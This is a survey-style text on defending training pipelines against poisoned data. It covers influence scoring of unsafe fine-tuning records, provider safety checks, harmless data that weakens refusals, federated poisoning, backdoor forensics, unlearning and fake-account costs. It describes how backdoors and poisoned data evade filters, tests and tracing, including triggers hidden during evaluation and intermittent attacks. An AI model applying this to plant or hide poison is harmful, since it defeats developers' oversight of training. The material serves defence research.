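The provider wants to know how a record will affect the model, but classifiers and judges assess only its content. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) try to estimate this effect directly. They start with a small target set of known unsafe examples, which might come from user reports, and look for training records that would make the model more likely to produce them.

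For each record, the program computes a gradient, which shows how training on that record would change the model's parameters. It then compares this with the gradient for the target set *T*:

Inf(*z*) = *η* cos(∇*ℓ*(*T*), ∇*ℓ*(*z*)),

where *ℓ* is the model's error on an example, ∇*ℓ* is its gradient, and *η* is the average learning rate. If training on record *z* would change the model in much the same direction as training on the unsafe examples, the cosine is close to 1 and the record gets a high score. To save memory, the program compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers. The defender then removes the highest-scoring records and retrains the model.

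This worked poorly when the target set consisted of long harmful answers written by the model. Most of the words in such an answer are ordinary, and their gradients obscured the signal from the few harmful ones. Pan and colleagues therefore used Llama Guard to search the training data for unsafe records. People checked the results, which numbered fewer than 200, and the confirmed records became the target set.

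The team tested the method on 41,573 ordinary conversations, to which they added unsafe records from one of two collections. ToxicChat supplied 97 unsafe answers and 127 safe answers to unsafe prompts, while XSTest-Response supplied 65 and 121. Each filter removed the 100 records it considered most suspicious. The attack success rate here is the share of unsafe test prompts that got an unsafe answer from a retrained Llama-3-8B model:

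| Filter | ToxicChat: unsafe records found | ToxicChat: attack success | XSTest-Response: unsafe records found | XSTest-Response: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.3% | – | 50% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 16.5% | 96.7% | 28.8% | 25% |
| Llama Guard | 34.0% | 90.0% | 86.4% | 50% |
| Wildguard | 47.4% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 15% |
| GradSafe | 47.4% | 93.3% | 68.2% | 25% |
| Influence scoring | 52.6% | 86.7% | 86.4% | 5% |

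GradSafe also uses gradients, but it checks how the model responds to a prompt and does not use the answer in the training data. All the filters did far better than chance, since 100 random records from the ToxicChat mixture would have only about a one-in-five chance of including any unsafe records.

On XSTest-Response, Llama Guard and influence scoring found the same share of unsafe records, but the model was much safer after filtering with influence scoring. This fits the researchers' argument that some unsafe records do more damage than others, and that a filter should look for the most damaging ones first.

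The evidence is limited, however. XSTest-Response had only 20 test prompts and ToxicChat had 30, so Wildguard and influence scoring differ by two prompts in one test and one in the other. Influence scoring also used some unsafe records that people had confirmed, which the other filters did not have. On ToxicChat, influence scoring left 46 unsafe records in the data and changed the outcome for only two prompts.

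Results for a second model, Gemma-2-9B, were more favourable. Influence scoring cut the attack success rate from 90% to 66.7% on ToxicChat and from 100% to 15% on XSTest-Response, compared with 80% and 20% for Wildguard. These rates are lower than for a model trained only on the ordinary conversations, probably because the filtered data still included safe answers to unsafe prompts.

*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training data, offers some independent support. It compared removing the 30 records an influence method ranked highest with removing Wildguard's top 30. Removing the influence method's picks improved safety more in the setting the benchmark calls homogeneous.

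Influence scoring can also look for problems that no moderation category covers. Pan and colleagues added 150 gender-biased examples to 10,000 short biographies labelled with occupations. Using Gemma, they found that 67 of the 100 records their method ranked highest were biased, compared with 50 for a general-purpose tool that compares the meaning of texts. Removing their method's top 100 records reduced Gemma's measured bias to the level of a model trained on unbiased data. For Llama, the method removed only a small part of the bias.

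A provider could use this method after discovering a particular kind of harm, because it would then have examples to search with. Using it on every new file would be harder, because the program must compute a gradient for each record and the provider must already know what it is looking for. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that their unsafe records came from one source at a time, and that attackers may be able to manipulate influence scores to hide unsafe data.

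### What providers say they check

According to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), providers' main safeguard is to run classifiers on the training file and reject it if they flag too much. Some providers also test the finished model.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two safety checks for fine-tuning GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. Before training, an automatic check scans the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a set level of severity, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the categories. After training, a program holds simulated conversations with the new model. If the model produces harmful content in the same categories too often, the customer can't deploy it.

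Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have set up their own content filters elsewhere. Microsoft doesn't charge for a model that fails, and its page gives no error rates for either check. None of the four categories is specifically for advice on committing crimes, though some of that advice might count as violence. OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning* guide lists such a category, called "illicit", along with others for threatening hate speech and highly sensitive data.

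OpenAI also tests models after training. Its *Safety checks* guide mentions checks on all fine-tuned models, and a customer's log in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* shows roughly when they happen. The service validated the files in seven seconds and produced the new model about 47 minutes later. The job then failed in a moderation test called "refusals_v3", apparently because of an internal fault rather than the model's answers.

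Other customers on OpenAI's forum complain of false alarms. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer quotes a message saying that the training file contains "too many examples that violate" the company's policies, but says that OpenAI's public moderation model flagged nothing, even with a very strict threshold. In *Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal*, someone building a therapy assistant reports that ChatGPT readily answered the same prompts one at a time, and that there seemed to be no way to appeal.

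These are the claims of frustrated customers, so they can't show how often the checks are wrong. A third case, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, is more useful because the customer trained twice on the same dataset with the same settings. The first model passed and the second failed. According to a forum reply, OpenAI had since released an update to prevent this. A provider should record which version of a check a file or model passed, since a later version may give a different result.

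OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service in stages. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide says that new users can no longer join, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives the dates:

| Date | Who can no longer start a fine-tuning job |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
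| 6 January 2027 | All remaining customers |

Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. A provider that stops accepting new training files still needs to monitor how people use the fine-tuned models it keeps running.

### Harmless examples that weaken safety

A content filter can't catch damaging examples that have no harmful content. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for such examples in Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of instructions and answers. They used keywords to remove openly harmful records, then ranked the rest by their similarity to known harmful examples, comparing either the model's internal representations of the records or their gradients. The gradient version also compared records with safe answers to the harmful questions in those examples.

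They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model that had already had safety training, on the 100 highest-ranked examples. They then gave it 520 harmful instructions and had GPT-3.5 rate the answers. The attack success rate is the share of answers that received the worst rating, averaged over five runs:

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0% | 0% |
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
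| 100 examples chosen by representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 examples chosen by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| The whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave a rate of 65.8%, so the harmless-looking Alpaca examples did about as much damage. The same examples also weakened other models. But the row for the whole dataset may matter more to an ordinary customer, because it involves no selection. Fine-tuning this model on all of Dolly, with the openly harmful records removed, would make it give fully harmful answers to nearly half of the test requests.

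Many of the highest-ranked examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics problems. He et al. also found that random samples of mathematics data did more damage than those from more varied collections. A provider can't reasonably ban lists and mathematics problems, and the customer who uploads them has done nothing wrong.

A low rank is not reliable evidence that a record is safe, so a provider cannot rely on keeping only the lowest-ranked examples. The 100 lowest-ranked examples from Alpaca gave an attack success rate of 3.8%, which is lower than random selection gave, but those from Dolly gave 17.5%, which is higher.

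Testing the finished model, as Microsoft and OpenAI do, should catch much of this accidental damage because the test doesn't depend on how the training data looked, but it may miss a deliberate attack. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a dataset can look harmless and the resulting model can behave well in tests, revealing a dangerous ability only when the attacker uses a trigger. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, show that checks on single examples, whether in training or in use, have limits that better classifiers can't remove.

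### Unsafe data in federated fine-tuning

When several organisations fine-tune a model together without sharing their data, the server can compare contributors with one another but cannot read their records. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, tested whether the aggregation rules used in federated learning can catch a client whose data is unsafe.

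They trained Llama2-7B with ten clients, each holding 500 examples. Seven had ordinary conversations from one of two collections, LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The other three had harmful instructions paired with harmful answers, either from a public dataset called BeaverTails or from another language model. The server chose three of the ten clients in each of 100 rounds. Afterwards, a classifier judged the model's answers to a standard set of harmful requests. These are the percentages it considered safe:

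| Defence | LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails | WildChat and BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat and generated data | WildChat and generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 66 | 43 | 66 | 43 |
| Plain average | 26 | 12 | 11 | 6 |
| Median | 24 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
| Trimmed mean | 26 | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Krum | 28 | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| DnC | 25 | 7 | 12 | 9 |
| FoolsGold | 25 | 11 | 12 | 6 |
| Residual | 24 | 11 | 10 | 6 |
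| Safety training with existing data | 44 | 18 | 34 | 13 |
| Safety training with data from another model | 84 | 82 | 83 | 73 |
| Safety training with the model's own data | 73 | 58 | 73 | 62 |

DnC screens for malicious updates using a method similar to spectral signatures, and Residual, another rule, reduces the weight of suspicious clients. None of the six rules improved safety by more than about five percentage points in this table, and several made it worse. On a cruder measure, which only checks for phrases typical of refusals, DnC gained 15 points in one setting. The paper's claim that existing defences help by at most 4% is therefore a little too strong, but no rule came close to undoing the damage.

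Ye and colleagues explain that honest and malicious clients were teaching the model nearly the same skill. Ordinary and harmful examples both train it to answer questions directly and in detail, so the resulting updates can look alike even when the topics are as different as cooking and crime. In a further test with five datasets, the similarities between updates showed no separate group of malicious clients, and Krum gave no weight to two honest clients.

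The main test was unusually hard for these rules. With three clients chosen at random each round, about 71% of rounds would include an attacker, and attackers would be the majority in about 18%. Krum's guarantee requires at least five participants to tolerate one attacker, so it didn't apply to any round. But the attack also worked with 50 and 100 clients, still with 30% of them malicious. With Krum, 11% and 14% of answers were safe, compared with 11% and 9% with plain averaging. A malicious share of 30% is far above what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for a service with a billion phones, though it might be possible in a small group of companies.

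The researchers' own defence repairs the combined model after federated training ends, without trying to identify malicious clients. The server trains the model on 1,000 more examples for 500 steps. Some are harmful instructions with safe answers, and the rest are ordinary instructions with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. The server can take these examples from existing datasets, generate them with another language model, or generate them with the combined model itself.

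Generating the examples with another model worked best, and usually made the final model safer than it would have been without an attack. It had little effect on helpfulness. In the first setting, the helpfulness score on a ten-point test rose from 4.14 to 4.23. When the model wrote its own examples, the score fell to 3.73. The extra training also improved safety whichever of the six aggregation rules the server had used, so a developer can combine it with any of them.

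This defence repairs the damage but doesn't identify the clients that caused it, so those clients can take part in the next project. The experiments also didn't test a backdoor that might survive the extra safety training. Ye and colleagues used only one base model, in a version without prior safety training, so the attack did more to prevent the model from learning to refuse than to remove an existing habit of refusing.

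Here, a contributor check failed on data that a record filter might well have caught. BeaverTails labels which answers people considered unsafe, and a moderation classifier would probably recognise many of them. But in federated learning, only the client could run that classifier on the data.

### What knowing the customer adds

The provider of a commercial fine-tuning service can read the records and knows which account uploaded them, so it can judge a file in light of the customer's purpose. Ayala's organisation had approval to change the content filters on its deployed models, but that approval didn't affect the check on its training data. A provider that considered such approvals when checking training data could accept violent examples from a company building a violence detector and still refuse them from an unknown account. OpenAI does something similar for biology, where organisations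 can apply for access to a less restricted version of its services.

An account's history can also reveal a pattern that is too weak to see in one file. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of clean records, and a customer uploads a file of 100 records that gets three flags. About 8% of clean files would get at least that many, so the provider learns little. If the customer uploads 20 such files, they have 60 flags in 2,000 records, compared with 20 expected from clean data. The chance that independent errors would produce at least 60 flags is less than one in a trillion.

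As with other contributor audits, though, the errors may not be independent. A hospital or content moderation company could easily trigger 60 false alarms because all its records are about injuries or abuse, so the provider should ask what the data is for before closing the account.

Reviewing past files also requires keeping them. Microsoft doesn't store training data for its safety checks and keeps only the final result, deployable or not. This protects customers' confidential data, but an investigator couldn't find a pattern of near misses from those results alone. A provider could do the calculation above by keeping the number of flags in each category, without keeping the text.

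Limits on each account would make it harder to find a gap in the filter by trial and error. Every rejection reveals something about what the filter detects, especially if the provider names the categories that triggered it. Honest customers need this information to correct their files. The provider could give it freely at first, then have someone review the account after several rejections.

OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk and applies escalating penalties. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, it receives an error and a warning by email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. These rules cover how people use models, and OpenAI doesn't describe them as applying to training files, but a provider could use the same steps for uploaded fine-tuning data.

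Penalising a whole organisation can be unfair when one of its users is responsible. OpenAI therefore recommends that businesses attach a stable, anonymous identifier to each user's requests, so that it can block only the responsible user. It also tells businesses to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts, which would let them return with no history.

A company can require customers to have an account only if it controls access to the model. When the model's parameters are public, anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune it privately, without going through account checks.

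## Tracing a discovered fault back to its source

Some poison will get past every check described so far, and the developer may learn of it only when a deployed model misbehaves. For instance, a road-sign classifier might read a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. The developer now has an example of what the poison does, which they lacked before training. To trace the fault to its source, they need the exact input and output, the model version that produced them, and that version's training data.

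### Working back from one wrong answer

Testing records one at a time doesn't work, because removing one of several hundred poisoned records barely changes the model. Testing every possible group would take far too long. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, also tried influence functions, which estimate how much each record contributed to an output. These gave less than 69% precision and recall against a simple backdoor. On ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

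One method removes groups of clean records until only the poisoned ones are left. For each record, it computes how the model's last layer would change if the model unlearned that record. It then divides the records into two clusters by the similarity of these changes.

Next, the program tests whether the fault depends on each cluster. It makes a copy of the model and trains it briefly to "forget" the cluster, by giving every label equal probability on those records while still giving the usual labels on the rest. If *F* is the original model and *F*⁻ is the copy, the cluster counts as innocent when

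*ℓ*(*F*⁻(*x*), *y*) ≤ *ℓ*(*F*(*x*), *y*),

where *x* is the input that caused the fault, *y* is the wrong label, and *ℓ* is a loss that is low when the model is confident in that label. In other words, forgetting an innocent cluster leaves the model at least as confident in its mistake. The program sets that cluster aside, divides the remaining records again, and stops when it can't remove any more.

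In one backdoor test, the model's loss was 0.09 originally, 0.02 after unlearning a clean cluster of training data, and 6.91 after unlearning a poisoned cluster. Unlearning the clean data strengthened the backdoor slightly because poisoned data then made up a larger share of what the model had learned.

Shan and colleagues traced 1,000 wrong answers for each of nine combinations of attack and dataset:

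| Attack | Training data | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on images, false labels | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| Patch on images, false labels | ImageNet | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Optimised patch, false labels | 2.6 million faces | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Eyeglasses as trigger, false labels | 762 faces | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Bullseye Polytope, correct labels | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
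| Bullseye Polytope, correct labels | ImageNet | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |
| Witches' Brew, correct labels | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Witches' Brew, correct labels | ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Trigger in software features, correct labels | 600,000 program files | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew make a model misclassify one chosen image without a trigger. The tracing results are far better than those of most record scorers. Spectral signatures, which the team adapted to the same task, had a precision of 95% for the patch on CIFAR-10 but only 43% for the eyeglasses and 2% for the program files.

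The poisoned records that the method missed may not matter much. In the eyeglasses test, leaving them out of the attack lowered its success by 0.08%, while leaving out the same number of randomly chosen poisoned records lowered it by 1.02%.

All of these models were classifiers, however, so the method may not work as well on a language model's free text. The false-label attacks also poisoned 10% of the data, ten times the share in the running example.

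A wrong answer may also have a cause other than poison. The model may have made an ordinary mistake, or someone may have altered the input to fool a clean model. Such errors usually depend on the model's fine details, so making the model forget either cluster disturbs them. The program therefore rules out poison if it can't clear either cluster in the first round. This was correct for all 2,500 ordinary mistakes and altered inputs that the team tested.

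### Attackers who plan for an investigation

Shan and colleagues gave attackers full knowledge of the training data and the tracing method. Some attackers altered the poison so that it affected the model more like clean data. In the attack on 2.6 million faces, this lowered precision to 95.9% but also cut the attack success rate from over 99% to 28%. Others added 10,000 harmless records designed to fill the gap between clean and poisoned data. Precision fell to 94.1% and the attack success rate to 21%.

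The paper's overview gives the worst loss of precision or recall as less than 4%, but the second attack lowered precision by 5.7 percentage points. That is still a small loss, and the attacker gave up most of the attack's success to cause it. Splitting the poisoned records into two different-looking groups had even less effect, because records that cause the same fault tend to change the model in similar ways.

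### From one record to everything its contributor sent

Once tracing has identified the records behind a fault, the developer can use the provenance log to find who sent them. The developer can then retrieve everything else from the same contributor, including poison that has not yet caused a visible fault. They can also look for other accounts with the same device or payment details, or other records that arrived in the same week, so a single wrong answer can lead to a search of thousands of records.

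The search can also implicate innocent people. If the method did as well on the running example as in its weakest test, with 98.4% precision and 96.8% recall, it would find 484 of the 500 poisoned records and wrongly flag about eight clean ones. If those eight came from eight different honest contributors, the developer would have 18 suspects, eight of them innocent. Precision can therefore be much lower for contributors than for records.

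In this case the developer could easily separate the two groups, since each malicious contributor would have about 48 flagged records and each honest one would have only one. Separating them would be harder if the attackers had diluted their poison, because each malicious contributor might then also have only one or two flagged records.

A poisoned record doesn't prove that its contributor meant harm. Someone may have stolen the contributor's account, an employee may have changed the label later, or the contributor may have copied the record from a poisoned website. An attacker could also plan a "false flag", a wrong answer designed to make the investigation blame an honest supplier. Shan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but did not test it. They recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone takes lasting action, and they consider blame possible only with reliable provenance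 records.

How certain the developer needs to be depends on the response. Setting aside a contributor's data during an investigation is easy to reverse, so a few flagged records may justify it. Closing the account or publicly accusing its owner should require evidence that rules out theft and later editing, such as a valid signature on the original record and a complete log of changes.

### Tracing a fault to federated clients

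A federated server has no records to cluster, so *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes how to trace the fault to clients through their updates. The server saves the current model and the clients' updates every ten rounds. With 100 clients and a small image classifier, 150 saved rounds took up 15 gigabytes. A language model with 14-gigabyte updates would need about 210 terabytes for the same number of clients and saved rounds.

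After someone finds a wrong answer *y* to an input *x*, the server gives client *i* the score

*sᵢ* = −Σ *αₜ* ∇*ℓ*(*x*, *y*; *wₜ*) · *gᵢₜ*,

where the sum runs over the saved rounds in which the client took part, *wₜ* is the model at the start of round *t*, *αₜ* is the learning rate and *gᵢₜ* is the client's update, rescaled to length 1. The score is high if the client's updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

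An honest client may score highly too. If a backdoor makes the model answer "bird", a client with mostly bird photographs also pushes it towards that answer. The server therefore computes another score, *sᵢ*′, using an image of random noise with the same label. The honest client's updates make "bird" more likely for almost any image, so both scores are high. Only *sᵢ* is high for a malicious client, because its updates mainly affect images with the trigger.

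The server groups clients with similar pairs of scores and treats the groups with a positive average *sᵢ* as suspects. It then divides each suspect group's total *sᵢ*′ by its total *sᵢ*, and flags a group as malicious if its ratio is no higher than the ratio for all suspects combined. Suppose 20 malicious clients each have an *sᵢ* of 10 and an *sᵢ*′ of 1, and ten bird photographers each have an *sᵢ* of 4 and an *sᵢ*′ of 8. The groups' ratios are 0.1 and 2, and the overall ratio is 100/240, or about 0.42, so the server flags only the malicious clients.

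The overall ratio is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, so at least one suspect group always falls at or below it. Whenever there are suspect groups, the server will therefore flag at least one as responsible, even if the wrong answer was an ordinary mistake. Jia and colleagues suggest also checking whether an attack caused the error. This check correctly classified 96% of 50 errors caused by an attack and 98% of 50 that were not.

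They ran 15 tests, covering three attacks on five datasets, with 20% of clients malicious. The server classified every client correctly in 11 of them. At worst, it flagged 3.8% of honest clients in one test and missed 12.5% of malicious ones in another. Without the noise image, it flagged between 10% and 16% of honest clients in 13 of the 15 tests. A version of Shan and colleagues' method adapted to clients flagged up to 37.5% of honest clients, even with access to the clients' data.

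Tracing also worked where a defence during training had failed. With FLTrust in place, two of the attacks on CIFAR-10 still had success rates of 64% and 97%, much higher than in FLTrust's original tests. The server traced both attacks to the right clients without accusing any others.

Attackers can make themselves harder to trace by behaving honestly some of the time:

| Chance of attacking in each round | Attack success | Malicious clients missed | Honest clients accused |
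|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 61% | 5% | 0% |
| 50% | 55% | 10% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 20% | 35% | 1.3% |

Attacking half the time seems to work fairly well for the attacker, since the attack keeps most of its effect and one malicious client in ten escapes. An attacker who knew which rounds the server saved might do better by behaving honestly only in those rounds. The server could prevent this by choosing which rounds to save at random.

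Jia and colleagues didn't test attacks in which fewer than 10% of clients were malicious, because they expected such attacks to fail. But Fung and colleagues' two attackers succeeded when only one honest client held the relevant data. Jia and colleagues' method also doesn't work against attacks that lower overall accuracy, or with ordinary secure aggregation.

### Removing the contributor's influence

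Deleting a contributor's records does not change a model that has already learned from them. The surest remedy is to retrain from scratch without those records, but this is expensive and works only if the developer has found enough of the poison. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) warns that unidentified poison can put the backdoor into the new model too.

This is a good reason to remove everything from a malicious contributor. In the running example, deleting only the records that tracing found would leave 16 poisoned ones. Deleting all the data from the ten malicious contributors would remove those too. In one of Jia and colleagues' federated tests, the server identified 18 of 20 malicious clients and retrained without them. The attack success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%, and accuracy rose slightly.

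A developer who has trained a separate model for each group of contributors, as some voting defences require, can retrain with much less computation. If all of the contributor's data went to one of 25 groups, the developer needs to retrain only that group's model.

For a single large model, the alternative is machine unlearning, which adjusts the trained model to approximate what retraining would have produced. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight such methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, an early language model. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned records and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. No method matched retraining across all the attacks.

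An attack with 1,250 poisoned images lowered the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Training it further on the remaining data raised accuracy to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining. But the same approach usually failed against attacks aimed at particular inputs, even though the model's general accuracy was good. Other methods made the classifier worse, and at least two left it no more accurate than guessing.

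Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effect of poisoned records is hard to undo. Poisoned records seem to move a model further than the same number of clean ones, so reversing this takes more training. They also seem to move it in directions that clean data hardly affects, so training on clean data doesn't move it back. The evidence for both comes from much simpler models. Souly and colleagues did almost eliminate a language-switching backdoor with further training, but they used examples of the correct behaviour, which a developer can write only after learning what the backdoor does.

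More recent results are mixed. *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning* (2025) reports a method that cut a backdoor's success rate from over 90% to about 10%, the same as retraining. Ordinary further training left it at about 18%, and two methods based on differential privacy left it at about 35% and 60%. *MUBox* (2025), which compares unlearning methods, finds that their effectiveness against poisoned data varies greatly with the type and setting of the attack.

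A developer who uses unlearning therefore has to test the result, but the usual tests can mislead. Most of the methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues studied passed a standard check for whether a model still remembers a record, but a more sensitive check found traces of the poison. Checking that the trigger no longer works isn't enough either. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) argues that a backdoor has little in common with the rest of the data, so a method may remove it and still leave much of what the model learned from the same contributor.

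Unlearning may be useful as a temporary repair while the developer retrains, provided that the known fault has stopped. If the model's failures could hurt people, it would be safer to withdraw it or return to a version from before the contributor joined.

### What must already be in place

Tracing can't start until someone notices a fault and recognises it as more than an ordinary mistake. A backdoor with a secret trigger may stay hidden until the attacker uses it, and by then the harm may be done. Shan and colleagues argue that the risk of being caught will deter attackers. That seems plausible for a data supplier with a contract and a reputation, but much less so for someone with a disposable account.

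The investigation also depends on what the developer kept. Their method needs the full training data, and Jia and colleagues' needs stored updates. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) points out that methods relying on stored gradients don't work for code-completion models, because their developers don't keep gradients. Keeping this material is also risky, because a hacker who breaks into a federated server after training could use the saved updates to learn about clients' private data. But a backdoor can appear at any time while the model is in use, and developers who delete training data early to protect privacy lose the ability to trace later faults. They therefore need to decide before training how long to keep the data.

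## When contributor checks can replace record scoring

In the running example, removing every flagged record leaves 350 of the 500 poisoned records, while removing every contributor with nine or more flags leaves only nine poisoned records. A developer who gets results like these can stop removing single records and rely on the contributor audit. However, the example favours the audit because the attackers can't easily open extra accounts, everyone sends 50 records, ten people send all the poison, and the other 990 are honest and work independently. If one of these conditions fails, the audit may do worse than the record scoring it replaced.

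### Spreading the poison thinly

Suppose that the 500 poisoned records come from 100 contributors, each of whom hides five among 45 clean ones. The scorer flags 30% of the poisoned records and 5% of the clean ones, so each of these contributors averages 3.75 flags, not far above the 2.5 for an honest contributor. Only 0.8% of them reach nine flags, so the audit catches about one of the 100, whereas removing every flagged record would still eliminate 150 of the 500 poisoned records.

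Milder dilution also works for the attacker:

| Poisoned records per contributor, out of 50 | Malicious contributors | Share of them caught | Poisoned records left, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 98% | 9 |
| 25 | 20 | 53% | 237 |
| 10 | 50 | 5% | 476 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.8% | 496 |

Lowering the threshold to five flags would catch about 32 of the 100 diluting contributors but also remove about 93 honest ones. About 342 poisoned records would remain, nearly as many as after record scoring, and the developer would lose about 6,100 clean records instead of 2,475.

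Collecting more records from each person helps, but slowly. If a malicious contributor poisons a share *d* of *n* records, the expected number of extra flags is

*nd*(*r* − *f*),

where *r* and *f* are the scorer's true and false positive rates. The number of records needed from each contributor therefore grows roughly with 1/*d*². When one record in ten is poisoned, the developer needs about 2,400 records per contributor to separate the two groups as well as 43 did before.

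Dilution also demands effort from the attacker, who needs 100 accounts and 4,500 acceptable clean records for the attack above. With only ten accounts and five poisoned records in each, an attacker would get 50 into the data, far fewer than the 250 that Souly and colleagues' backdoor needed. Dilution is therefore most dangerous when accounts are easy to get.

### One record from each account

If accounts cost almost nothing, the attacker can open 500 and send one poisoned record from each. No fake account can then have more than one flag, so a threshold of nine catches none of them. A threshold of one would catch 30% of the fake accounts, but it would also remove 92% of the honest contributors, because someone who sends 50 clean records will usually have at least one flagged by chance. The developer could apply the lower threshold only to accounts with a single record. Among those, the audit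 would catch 30% of the fake accounts and 5% of the honest ones, the same rates at which the scorer flags poisoned and clean records.

No cleverer method of grouping would solve this. Chen, Li and Moitra (2019), in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, note that when each user sends one record, an error in proportion to the malicious share is unavoidable. For *m* records per contributor and a malicious share *α*, the lower limit on the error that Qiao and Valiant proved is

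*α*/√(2*m*).

If 1% of contributors are malicious, this limit is 0.7% with one record each and 0.1% with 50.

A developer could refuse any account that sends fewer than 50 records. The attacker would have to add 49 clean records to each poisoned one, or 24,500 in total. That might deter an attacker who has to take photographs, but a language model can easily write that much ordinary text. The audit would catch only about 0.1% of these accounts.

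### When adding up scores doesn't help

If the scorer flags 5% of both poisoned and clean records, malicious and honest contributors will both average 2.5 flags in 50 records, or 250 in 5,000.

Contributors' flag totals can even be misleading. The language-model judge that Draganov and colleagues tested flagged clean records more often than poisoned ones when it had no information about the attack. At its error rates, an honest contributor with 50 records would get about four flags, while a malicious one would usually get none. A developer who removed the contributors with the most flags would remove honest people and keep the attackers.

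An audit that retrains the model without one contributor's data doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't use record scores. But if it compares contributors only with one another, it works only if most of them are honest. Qiao and Valiant point out that when at least half the sources are malicious, the attacker's version of the data is as plausible as the true one. The developer then has to accept several candidate answers or find some verified data.

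Baracaldo and colleagues suggest a version of their audit for this situation. The developer trains one model on part of the trusted set and another on the same part plus one contributor's records, then compares the two models on the rest of the trusted set. Other contributors' data never enters the comparison, so a dishonest majority can't distort it. The researchers expect this to work better against heavy poisoning, given enough trusted data, but they leave testing it to future work.

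### What a fake identity costs

The term "Sybil attack" comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which showed that strangers on a large network can't prove they are separate people without a trusted authority to vouch for them, except under unrealistic conditions. For example, a website might ask each new account to solve a puzzle that keeps an ordinary phone busy for a minute. A computer 1,000 times as fast could solve 1,000 puzzles in that minute and pass for 1,000 phones. If accounts take the test at different times, even one phone can pass for any number of people by solving the puzzles one after another.

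Referrals have a similar weakness. If any three members can vouch for a newcomer, an attacker with three accounts can let in as many others as they like.

Developers therefore usually rely on an outside authority, such as a phone company, a bank or a government. Baracaldo and colleagues give the example of a fraud detector trained on credit card records. A customer can lie about a transaction but can't change the account it was posted to, so the account is a fairly reliable way to group the data.

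*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study of fake votes in a public ranking of language models, breaks the attacker's cost into parts that also apply to training data:

cost = ⌈*N*/*m*⌉ × *c*(account) + *N* × *c*(action) + *c*(setup).

Here *N* is the number of poisoned records, *m* is the number the attacker can safely send from one account, and the brackets mean rounding up. The other terms are the prices of an account, of each record, and of any preparation. An audit forces the attacker to dilute the poisoned records with clean ones, which lowers *m* and raises the total cost. An identity check raises the price of an account.

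Checking a phone number raises that price only slightly. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that, in the year to July 2025, sellers charged an average of $0.26 to get a fake account past text-message verification in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo-ID rules. At those prices, the 100 accounts in the dilution example would cost $26 or $493, and the 500 single-record accounts $130 or $2,465. Some purchases fail, however. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large seller and more than 90% with another.

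Checking identity documents is a stronger defence but takes more work. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that, in practice, making sure each person has only one identity requires a manual or in-person process. The authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities. Even then, an attacker may be able to buy an account that has already passed. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a shop selling TikTok accounts advertised as having passed China's real-name check.

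A developer could also ask for a refundable deposit and keep it if the contributor fails the audit. With a $20 deposit, the ten undiluted attackers in the running example would lose nearly all of their $200. The 100 diluting accounts would deposit $2,000 but lose only about $17 on average, because the audit would catch so few of them. A deposit that attackers expect to get back mainly ties up their money, and it may drive away honest people who can't spare $20.

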